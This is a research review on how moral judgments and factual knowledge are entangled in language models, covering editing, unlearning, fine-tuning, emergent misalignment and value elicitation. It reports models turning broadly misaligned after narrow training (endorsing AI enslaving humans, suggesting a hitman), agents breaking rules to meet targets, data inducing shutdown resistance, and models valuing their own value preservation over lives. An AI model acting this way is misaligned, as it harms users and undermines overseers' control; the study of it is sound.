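Editing a model's response to one moral scenario can also change its responses to others. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, made such edits and then tested the model on other scenarios. They report that a single edit could produce "extensive shifts" in accuracy on moral questions, up or down depending on the edit, though they show these shifts only in charts. They also measured Llama 3 8B's performance on four general tests. The right-hand column gives the range of average scores for three editing methods, each used both to make the model behave better and to make it behave worse.

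| Test | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.2% | 61.0 to 62.0% |
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 33.0% | 32.7 to 33.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.6% | 99.4 to 99.6% |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.2% | 84.5 to 85.2% |

Taken at face value, these results are the best evidence any weight edit has produced for the first half of a double dissociation. Moral answers changed across many scenarios, while no general score fell by more than 1.2 percentage points. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern with steering, which changed answers to a moral questionnaire but barely changed MMLU scores.

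But two of the four tests could hardly have detected damage. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ are "yes", so a model that always said "True" would score about as well as Llama 3 8B did before editing. The mathematics score is suspiciously high for a small model that had to answer with a bare number, which suggests lenient marking. NaturalQuestions is the most useful of the four, because the model has to recall an answer without help and can't do well by guessing. Its score didn't fall noticeably.

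The moral shift could also have occurred because the edit made the model more willing to say "acceptable". Many moral tests expect one of two answers, such as acceptable or unacceptable, so this change would affect all of them at once. It would leave factual questions alone because those have different answers. On a test in which half the acts are acceptable, a model that approved of everything would score 50%. Only an accuracy well below that would show that the edit had reversed the model's judgments and not just its choice of words. A factual test with the same two answers, such as whether a claim about chemistry is acceptable or unacceptable, would help separate these explanations.

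In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci steer a model toward a chosen ethical framework while it runs. They find where the pathways for different frameworks come together and then separate inside the model, and block the unwanted branches. This increases the share of reasoning that follows the chosen framework. They designed the method to preserve general competence. Even if it does so perfectly, it replaces one kind of moral reasoning with another, so it wouldn't show that a model could lose moral judgment altogether and keep its knowledge.

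### Removing knowledge instead

To show the other half of a double dissociation, researchers need an intervention that removes knowledge and spares moral judgment. Unlearning is an obvious candidate because researchers often use it to remove private data, copyrighted text or dangerous information from a model's weights. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make a chosen text less likely.

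An early example showed how hard it is to remove only the intended knowledge. In *Eraser*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made Llama 2 unlearn instructions for building bombs, then asked it what potassium nitrate is used for. The original model had listed nine uses, including fertilizer and food preservation. The new one mentioned unspecified medical and industrial applications and advised using the substance only as directed by a professional or the manufacturer. This one answer can't show whether unlearning removed knowledge of the other uses or made the model's answers more cautious.

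The same team found that unlearning random text also made the model better at resisting attempts to extract harmful answers, but worsened its general performance. Similarly, a model that gives fewer moral verdicts after unlearning may have lost something specific to morality, or it may just be a worse model. To tell which, an experiment would need to include a comparison model that unlearns an equal amount of unrelated text.

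To limit the damage, the Eraser method also trains the model to keep answering ordinary questions about the things named in the harmful text and to keep refusing harmful requests. The model loses knowledge but keeps its refusals, which in one respect resembles the missing half of a double dissociation. But because Eraser trains the model to keep refusing, the refusals' survival doesn't show that they were separate from the knowledge to begin with. Refusing to explain how to make a bomb is also different from judging that making one is wrong.

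Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made 100 sets of 50 passages for a model to forget. After each round of unlearning, they tested the model on the forgotten passages, on other passages about the same topic, and on the other nine topics. They used two models and three unlearning methods. On average, the damage always extended to other topics, though it was greatest for the forgotten passages, smaller for the rest of the same topic, and smallest for other topics.

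The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after gradient ascent. The second column shows how many times more surprising the passages became to the model. The last two columns show how often the model correctly answered multiple-choice questions about the passages.

| Passages | Increase in perplexity | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of unlearning | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
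| Same topic | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Gradient ascent is the crudest of the three methods, since nothing in it protects other knowledge. It lowered the model's accuracy by 9.3 percentage points on the target material, 3.6 on related passages and 2.9 on unrelated topics. The model still answered more than half the questions about the target correctly, so the unlearning was incomplete as well as indiscriminate. The other two methods did far less damage, but they also had little effect on the target passages, which became at most 1.65 times more surprising to the model.

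Su and colleagues express the spread as a ratio, which would be useful for moral edits as well:

leakage = log(increase in perplexity elsewhere) ÷ log(increase in perplexity for the target)

A ratio of zero means that the damage stayed within the target, and a ratio of one means that it was equally large elsewhere. The averages in the table give a ratio of about 0.78 for the same topic and 0.52 for other topics. The behaviour-editing study could have reported a similar figure by dividing the change in factual answers by the change in moral answers, if it measured both on the same scale. A low ratio would be stronger evidence of selectivity than a small loss on a general benchmark, because a weak intervention causes only a small loss whether or not it is selective.

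The team could also predict much of the damage before any unlearning, mainly from how similar the two sets of passages were in content and wording. For Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, their best predictor explained 71% of the variation in damage on a held-out topic. If the same holds for moral text, unlearning moral judgments could damage an unusual amount of other knowledge. Potassium nitrate comes up in a few fields, but people make moral judgments about medicine, war, money, schools and family life, so the passages to forget would resemble text on all of these. This is a conjecture, since none of the passages in the study was chosen for its moral content.

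*PreUnlearn* also cites earlier work in which scores on standard benchmarks stayed high after unlearning had corrupted much other knowledge. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence that a moral intervention did no harm. Damage is most likely in knowledge close to the target. For a moral edit, that means knowledge of norms and of the facts that moral verdicts depend on, which general tests mostly leave out.

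Neither unlearning study tested moral verdicts after removing knowledge. Such a test needs carefully chosen questions, because some verdicts should change when the facts disappear. A model that has lost the fact that peanuts can kill an allergic child should no longer condemn somebody for slipping one into the child's lunch. Its new verdict would be sound given the remaining information, so it shouldn't count as damage to moral judgment. A fair test would include the relevant facts in the question, such as that the peanut could kill the child, so that the model only had to judge whether the act was wrong. If the model still condemned the act, the unlearning would have removed the knowledge without removing the moral judgment.

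## Does training on facts change values, and does training on values change knowledge?

Fine-tuning teaches a model something new instead of removing something, as unlearning does, so it can directly test whether the model's values and factual knowledge are entangled. If they share weights, training the model on new facts should disturb its values, and training it on new behavior should disturb its knowledge.

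Researchers have found that training on facts can change a model's values and that training on values can change its knowledge. Shared weights could cause these effects, but so could information the training examples carry about their writer. For example, a list of birds under long-abandoned names suggests a writer from another century, and a model trained on it may adopt that writer's outlook. The model would be inferring the outlook from the facts, which wouldn't require knowledge of birds and moral judgment to share any weights. A good experiment therefore changes either the facts or the apparent writer while holding the other fixed.

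### Facts that change a model's outlook

Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) that a model trained on outdated bird names behaved as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, count six datasets in that paper that produce effects of this kind. The result shows that narrow factual training can shift a model's whole manner of answering. It is poor evidence that the model's beliefs have changed, since the model could be playing a nineteenth-century character without believing what it says.

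An older study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), used facts that imply much less about their writer. It trained base models of three sizes as *reward models*, which score answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give the higher-scoring ones. These models learned to score true statements above false ones from four collections of everyday, scientific and encyclopaedic facts. They then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection. Larger models usually leaned further left.

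The team checked whether the facts themselves were political. They found political content in about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also considered whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a style. A simple model that uses only short runs of words showed a similar lean for one collection but no clear pattern for the other three, so style probably explains only part of the result.

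Accuracy may explain some of the lean, since left-leaning statements about climate change may be closer to the science. But the lean was strongest on labor unions, where facts settle much less of the disagreement, and it reversed on taxes and the death penalty. The assent signal Lu and colleagues described suggests another explanation. A model that learns to reward what it would call true may also reward what it would endorse. It would then mix truth with political approval when it endorses a statement, even if it stored facts and values separately. This is a conjecture, and Fulay and colleagues left the cause open.

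### Separating the facts from the voice

Later work has better controls. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on accurate answers to 100 questions about food safety. One version of the answers was written plainly, and the other gave the same content in the style of a wellness magazine, describing food as pure or compromised. They scored the models' answers on other topics for credulity. On health, the score was 0.10 before training, about 0.04 after training on the plain version and 0.59 after training on the wellness version.

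The facts were the same in both versions, so the voice caused the difference. The wellness model also pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions. Part of the rise in credulity may only reflect style, though, because the wellness model's score rose even on control questions, from 0.34 to 0.61.

The same team trained models on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers, all in dry academic prose. The right-leaning training moved answers on unrelated topics to the right by 0.19 on average, and the left-leaning training moved them to the left by 0.17. On eight open questions about the model's opinion of various groups of people, 28% of the right-trained model's answers were extreme, compared with none of the original model's. The right-trained models also preferred to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise. These choices aren't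 political, so some of the spread seems to come from word association.

These answers were factually defensible, but each slanted set emphasised one side's arguments, so the training data already contained values. The experiment therefore mainly shows that values spread from economics to other subjects. The balanced set is closer to a test of facts alone. It also moved the model to the right of its starting point, which could mean that economic facts have a political lean or that the original model leaned left on economics. The effects were smaller in other models. In Gemma-3 12B, right-leaning training produced a shift of 0.04 and left-leaning training a shift of 0.09.

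*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) shows why training in opposite directions is an important control. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies' political answers changed considerably, but in similar ways and in no clear partisan direction. For example, both supported the right to bear arms more strongly than the original model did. If Terry had trained only the southern copy, that change would have looked like a conservative shift.

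Much of the change may have been noise. When Terry asked the coastal model to explain its full support for abortion, one reply was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that training on ordinary language tasks, such as summarisation, also moves models' scores on a popular political quiz. So a political shift after factual training is weak evidence that knowledge and values are entangled, unless the shift is in a consistent direction and matched controls don't show the same pattern.

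### From insecure code to broad misconduct

The best-known case involves training on conduct. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and gave no warning. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

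In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than its content. The misaligned models still usually refused openly harmful requests, so they hadn't simply lost their safety training.

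False facts can have the same effect. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. The average harmfulness of the models' replies rose from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 after training on insecure code. The prompts were meant to provoke harmful replies, and the researchers counted only the worst of ten replies to each, so these figures describe what the models could do more than what they usually did.

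A list of wrong trivia answers suggests a speaker who doesn't care about the truth, so the trivia result may not be the pure case of facts changing values that it appears to be. A better test would compare errors that suggest carelessness or malice with errors an honest person would make, such as the mistaken beliefs of a good astronomer in 1500. If only the first kind made the model harmful, the cause would be the implied speaker and not the false beliefs.

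### What happens to knowledge

The most useful evidence on knowledge comes from *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on replies to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance. One version of the replies was written as an evil character, while the other gave incorrect advice from no particular character.

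| Training data | Malicious replies afterwards | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Evil character | Many more | Almost unchanged |
| Incorrect advice | Almost none | Lower across subjects |

At face value, this is close to a double dissociation, because one kind of training changed the models' conduct but not their knowledge, and the other did the reverse. But the first column measures conduct rather than moral judgment, and a model that plays a villain may still judge villainy wrong. The drop in MMLU scores may not show lost knowledge either, since a model trained on incorrect advice may have learned to give wrong answers without forgetting the right ones. On a test with four options, a model that had forgotten everything would score about 25%, and one that deliberately avoided the right answer would score lower. The near absence of malice after training on incorrect advice also conflicts with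 experiments cited by Betley and colleagues, in which training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

The same ambiguity affects tests of truthfulness. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment and found that results worsened by 19.5 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. The TruthfulQA result could mean that the model became less knowledgeable or more willing to lie, and the rise in deception suggests that lying is at least part of the explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that a common measure of misalignment doesn't distinguish it from a general loss of ability, and its own benchmark reports the two separately.

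The GSM8K mathematics scores of Graham and colleagues' politically trained models changed by no more than one percentage point. Among all their models, only one trained on false claims about food changed by more, losing 16.2 points. But mathematics has little to do with politics. In reply to a question about a controversial author, a model trained on right-leaning economics asserted that most of the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white Americans is genetic, a claim the original model had dismissed. This is a causal claim, so the training had changed what the model would assert as fact. One reply doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that researchers should look for changes in what models claim about contested facts, which mathematics tests don't cover.

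### Do the misaligned models still know right from wrong?

If a misaligned model still judged other people's acts correctly, training would have changed its conduct but not its moral verdicts. A simple test would be to give a model the ETHICS scenarios before and after the training that misaligns it. None of these studies did this, but there is some indirect evidence.

When Vaugrante and colleagues asked their models to describe themselves, the trivia models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 on average, compared with close to zero for the original models. The average fell to 0.14 after further training on the correct answers. Because the trivia models rated themselves as harmful when they gave harmful advice, they seem to have kept their knowledge of what harm is.

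The trivia models may instead have called themselves evil because they had learned to give wrong answers, and "evil" is the wrong answer when an assistant is asked whether it is good or evil. The models trained on insecure code, which were not taught to answer wrongly, rated themselves less harmful, at 0.36, but their conduct was also less harmful, so either explanation fits. Questions about other people would help to settle this. If the trivia models are answering wrongly out of habit, they should also call a kind nurse cruel, which they should not do if their self-ratings reflect their own conduct.

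The trivia models' moral opinions also changed, moving from the original models' side of the scale to slightly past the midpoint on a questionnaire about moral foundations. The models trained on insecure code showed weaker and less consistent shifts. Respondents rate how well general statements describe their views, so the answers may belong to a character the model is playing.

Ordinary models often judge their own misconduct to be wrong. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave models tasks in which breaking a rule would help them meet a performance target, then asked each model to judge its own actions in a separate conversation. Seven of the 11 models that had misbehaved rated at least 82% of their misaligned runs unethical. Grok-4.20, for example, rated 46 of its 49 misaligned runs unethical. None of these models had been made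 misaligned through narrow training, so the result shows only that a model's moral judgments can differ from its conduct, as they did in Reblitz-Richardson's hospital scenario.

*Emergent Alignment* (2026) uses this difference. During fine-tuning, the model judges whether its own actions are ethical, and the training discourages those it judges unethical. This reduced emergent misalignment. The method would be unlikely to work if the model's ethical judgment got worse as soon as its behavior did.

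### Three explanations

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training spreads so widely. The explanations differ in what they predict for knowledge and for moral verdicts.

| What the training changes | Knowledge | Verdicts on other people's acts | Where the misconduct spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character the model plays | Intact, though the character may lie | Intact, but the character may misreport them | Wherever that character would behave differently |
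| A shared good-bad direction | Mostly intact | Weakened or reversed, for manners and prudence too | To every kind of evaluation |
| Weights that many abilities share | Partly lost | Partly lost, in no consistent direction | Irregularly, depending on the state of the weights |

The first explanation has the most support. It accounts for why training on insecure code did no harm when the user had requested the code, since helping a teacher by supplying flawed examples isn't malicious. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for the features responsible. According to Betley and colleagues' summary, training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active on questions unrelated to code. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested an intervention that used training to bring a persona closer to the model's default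 one. Behaviour that the model later learned under that persona then spread more broadly.

Recovery can also be quick. In the largest GPT-4.1 model, Vaugrante and colleagues reduced harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.18 by training on correct answers to the same 800 questions. The original values had probably survived, since 800 trivia answers seem unlikely to rebuild a set of values from nothing. The two smaller models recovered less fully.

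Some evidence also supports the second explanation. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work in which different kinds of harmful training converged on one direction for general misalignment. Non-moral training can have similar effects, as we would expect if the model had a shared scale of good and bad. In *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, 5.9% of a model's coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences. Woodruff's experiment on unpopular tastes produced a larger effect.

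But a shared direction for misalignment could represent a kind of character rather than the direction a model uses to judge conduct, in which case the first two explanations would describe the same thing. Misaligned models also differ in ways that a single scale doesn't explain well. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice tends to produce models that recommend harmful things.

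*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes the simplest version of the third explanation, that narrow training wears away earlier safety training. Betley and colleagues found that base models, which have had no safety training, also became misaligned after training on insecure code, which is a serious problem for this explanation. They had to test these models inside a coding task, where it is harder to tell insecure code from a misaligned answer, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

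Other results suggest that the state of the weights matters. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same insecure-code training made some pretraining checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on lists of numbers written by a misaligned model can make another model misaligned, even when the lists contain no numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A reader would find nothing malicious in these lists, so it is hard to explain the effect by saying that the numbers evoke a malicious character.

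*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a regular pattern in this spread across finished models. After training on unsafe medical answers, for example, the rate of unsafe medical answers predicted the rate of unsafe home repair advice along nearly the same line, whatever the model's family or size (R² = 0.97). We would expect haphazard damage to shared weights to affect different models very differently, so the spread seems to depend mostly on how the two subjects are related, which different models could learn from similar text.

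### Looking for safety in the weights

A more direct way to test for sharing is to compare how training changes the weights. An *update* is the weights after training minus the weights before. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) used five models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters to compare updates from safety training, training on harmful replies and training on mathematics problems.

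They found the main directions of each update, meaning those that account for most of its size, and measured how far two sets of directions coincide:

overlap = sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of directions ÷ number of directions in the smaller set

When each set has one direction, this score equals the c² from the first section. It ranges from 0 for perpendicular sets to 1 for identical sets. Two random sets of 400 directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions would score about 0.1, so only a score above that would indicate real sharing.

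All the weight updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but not in the pattern expected if the weights had a region for safety. Safety training and harmful training should both change such a region, in opposite ways, and mathematics training should have little effect on it. In models with ordinary alignment training, the update from harmful training overlapped most with the update from mathematics training. In models trained only for safety, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one.

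The first result may partly reflect a common starting point, since the harmful and mathematics updates began from the same finished model, while the alignment update began from the base model. The starting points can't explain the second result, in which the safety update was closer to the mathematics update than to the harmful one.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tried to filter harm out of models trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful replies, by removing the part of the training update that lay along the main safety or alignment directions. In Qwen-2.5 3B, unfiltered training raised accuracy in mathematics from 61% to 73% and a harm score from 1.47 to 1.99, on a scale from 1 to 5. The filtered version with the lowest harm score, 1.49, reached only 63% in mathematics, so it lost most of the gain from training.

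This happened because almost any change along the main directions of safety training strongly affects behaviour. When the team kept only the part of the mathematics update along these directions, the model generally improved more than when they kept the part along an equal share of random directions. Doing the same with the harmful update made the model more harmful. A filter on these directions therefore limits how much a model changes, without distinguishing good changes from bad ones.

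The result is a strong argument against one kind of safeguard, but it is less informative about moral judgment and factual knowledge. The useful skill was mathematics, and the safety training taught models to give harmless replies and refuse harmful requests. Neither tests whether a model can recall facts or judge conduct. The method also detects only large, linear patterns, so it could miss a small set of weights that matters specifically for safety.

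### Training data as a cause of entanglement

If fine-tuning can create links between values and other content, differences in training may also explain why these links are stronger in some models than in others. Cho and colleagues found little support for a rival explanation, that models have too few dimensions to keep every property separate. The number of dimensions in a model's hidden state was almost unrelated to how much morality affected its ratings of grammar (correlation −0.05) or price (−0.10).

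Models trained on more text showed less leakage into grammar (correlation −0.71), but this result came mainly from one family, Qwen3, and the correlation for price was only −0.06. Models in the same family tended to be entangled to a similar degree, which suggests that something in how their developers trained them affects entanglement. The comparison can't identify what, because families differ in their data, architecture and later training. Testing whether the data are responsible would require training the same model on different mixtures of text.

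People may not be able to tell from reading training data how it will change a model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues searched for small training sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways, and collected 6,575 of them for eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of 64 sets were right 63% of the time when picking out a behaviour that the training would cause, compared with 50% by guessing and 86% for a leading language model. Because the team searched for such sets, the collection doesn't show how common they are. But they also cite an accidental case, in which data meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, and the problem was discovered only after the model's release.

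## What entanglement means for extracting and auditing a model's values

People usually look for values inside a language model for one of two reasons. Some want moral guidance, so they try to extract what the model has learned about right and wrong and use it to train or supervise other systems. Others want to audit the model, which means finding out what it will act on. Accurate knowledge of moral norms is enough for guidance, whether or not the model has any values of its own. An audit must also establish whether the model will act on those norms, since it could know them without following them, as a con artist does.

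### Drawing moral judgments out of base models

Developers usually teach models morality with human labels, which are expensive and carry the labelers' biases. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried to obtain moral judgments from base models without such labels. They used Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an existing method that looks for the set of labels that fits together best by the model's own lights. Each item is a claim to mark true or false, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". A set of labels gets a score:

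score = how well the labels predict one another − penalty for contradictions

To calculate the first term, the algorithm shows the model each item together with all the other items and their current labels, records the log-probability of that item's label, and adds up the results. The penalty applies if, for example, the labels rank A above B and also B above A.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the algorithm searches step by step:

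1. Label a few items at random.
2. Pick an item, new or already labeled, and propose a label for it.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, occasionally keep the change anyway, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

Researchers can then fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments by crowd workers. ICM's labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time in every model. The chat versions of the models did worse, even with many labeled examples in the prompt. ICM also helped, unevenly, on four parts of the ETHICS benchmark.

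| Part of ETHICS | Model | Base model asked directly | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Commonsense morality | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58% | 80% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |

The third benchmark combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. A model makes an error if it fails to affirm a right for some group. Base models made errors 11.97% of the time, chat models 9.85% and ICM 4.1%. The team interprets these errors as social bias, but some may be correct answers to a factual question. For example, one statement is that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country and return. The answer "false" may reflect factual knowledge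 of how the North Korean government treats its citizens. Error rates were much lower when the statements said that people *should* have these rights, which fits this explanation. ICM's lower error rate may therefore be partly due to interpreting the ambiguous statements as claims about what rights people should have.

ICM's results are best read as evidence that a model knows moral norms, rather than as evidence of its own values. ICM looks for labels that predict one another, and more than one moral code can pass that test. If the items were about duelling, an eighteenth-century officer's code of honour would produce a coherent set of labels, and so would a modern pacifist's opinions. ICM would tend to return whichever set the model could predict more easily, which need not be one it endorses. The benchmarks can't distinguish knowledge of norms from values, because they measure agreement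 with human judgments, and Norm Bank is presented as a record of what people think. Still, knowledge of norms is most of what someone needs if they want a guide to ordinary morality. The results also support the view that moral understanding comes from pretraining, more directly than the probe in *Decoded but Unused* does, because ICM gets actual answers out of base models.

### Knowing human values and caring about them

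AI safety researchers have long argued about how much this kind of success should reassure us. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) discussed researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Barnett argued that they had expected it to be difficult both to specify a function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could, and to make an AI care about maximizing that function. Since GPT-4 could already give sensible answers to ethical questions, he thought they should conclude that the first problem was easier than they had expected.

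Barnett argued that GPT-4's judgments are available to us, since people can ask it about an outcome and use the answer. An AI that privately understood morality might instead lie or stay silent. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI never to understand them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because a complicated target is harder to get into an AI's preferences, even if the AI can predict it well. He also doubted that everyday morality is the right target. He would rather give a powerful AI goals such as low impact on the world, which he thinks ordinary human life doesn't teach. Another commenter answered that people do write about such goals, so a model can learn the concepts from text.

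One critic compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a random stranger. It takes very little code to make an AI place the call, but that doesn't make the AI act on the advice. A defender of Barnett's position replied that the comparison is unfair because a stranger is slow and lacks context, while a language model built into the AI could use everything the AI knows about the situation. This is a good answer to worries about the quality of the advice, but it doesn't explain why the AI would follow it.

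In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, most of the models that broke rules to meet a target also judged most of those violations unethical. An audit based only on their moral judgments could have missed the danger.

Several commenters asked what evidence there is that a model merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Entanglement between moral verdicts and knowledge can't answer this, because it would show only that the same parts of the network produce both. Whether the model shares the preferences depends on whether its verdicts control what it does.

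### Utilities fitted to choices

An auditor could instead ignore what a model says is right and study what it chooses. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which they would prefer. They asked about each pair repeatedly, with the options in both orders, then tried to give each outcome a score that would explain the choices.

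Their model gives each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. A good fit means that the choices are consistent enough to come from a single ranking. The fit improved with scale, and the largest models went round in circles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) less than 1% of the time.

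The team also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's hidden state as it processed a description of the outcome. In larger models, these probes accounted for the model's choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models represent value systems internally, and that these systems do more than repeat opinions from the training data.

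However, a model that knows what people want could pass both tests. Nearly everyone prefers less poverty to an asteroid strike, so knowledge of human norms alone would produce an orderly ranking, and a probe could read that ranking from the hidden state. Another experiment by the same team makes this explanation hard to dismiss. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians and calculated utilities for each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. The method can therefore recover the values of a character the model is playing, and the default assistant may be one more character. If so, an auditor would still want to know the assistant's values, since people use the assistant, but those values might change when the model plays another role.

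The paper's best-known result is a set of exchange rates between lives in different countries. To calculate them, the team fitted a curve, a ln N + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country and compared the curves. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life appeared to be worth about ten American lives.

The strongest criticism is that these figures combine values with beliefs. The prompt asks about the state of the world that each statement *implies*. News that doctors have saved someone from malaria in the United States also implies that there is malaria in the United States, which is bad, so a reader could prefer the same news from Nigeria and still value both lives equally. One critic reran the published experiment, which concerned terminal illness, with prompts that spelled out who would die under each option. The number of American lives that GPT-4o would trade for one Japanese life fell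 from about 6.2 to 1.7. The paper's first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare implied states of the world, and that letting the model reason first also brought the rates much closer to one. This reply defends the method but weakens the claim that the rates measure how much a model values a life.

### Verdicts that move with the setting

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that utilities stayed stable when they translated the questions, reworded them or placed them after long software logs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. Five models compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task.

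The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two contexts. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, and money above debt. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The order was least stable for animal welfare, human life and the AI's own survival, and an auditor would care most about the last two. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing changes to an AI's values ranked above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none for any other task.

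The ratio between the utilities of two outcomes also changed with context. For a typical pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This overstates the usual change, because it compares the two extremes and some of the spread is noise. Between two contexts, the ratio changed by a factor of 1.55 on average. The largest changes, such as a 155-fold change among the least stable pairs in Mistral Small 4, probably come from dividing by utilities close to zero. Trhlik and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected.

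Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how models' moral verdicts respond to relevant details. They wrote up to three variations of each of 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. One variation spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with the decision-maker's friends or family. Across 22 models, most variations made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to favor breaking the rule. Models that firmly favored following the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so their strictness did not indicate that their verdicts were stable.

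In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's judgments shifted too. Family ties raised support for breaking the rule by 12.2 points, vivid suffering by 10.5 and explicit benefits by 8.3. Most models, by contrast, responded most strongly to explicit benefits. A model could also agree with people on the original dilemmas but respond differently to the variations. GPT-4o-mini, for example, matched the human verdict on 65% of the originals, but the correlation between its shifts and people's ranged from 0.28 to 0.50.

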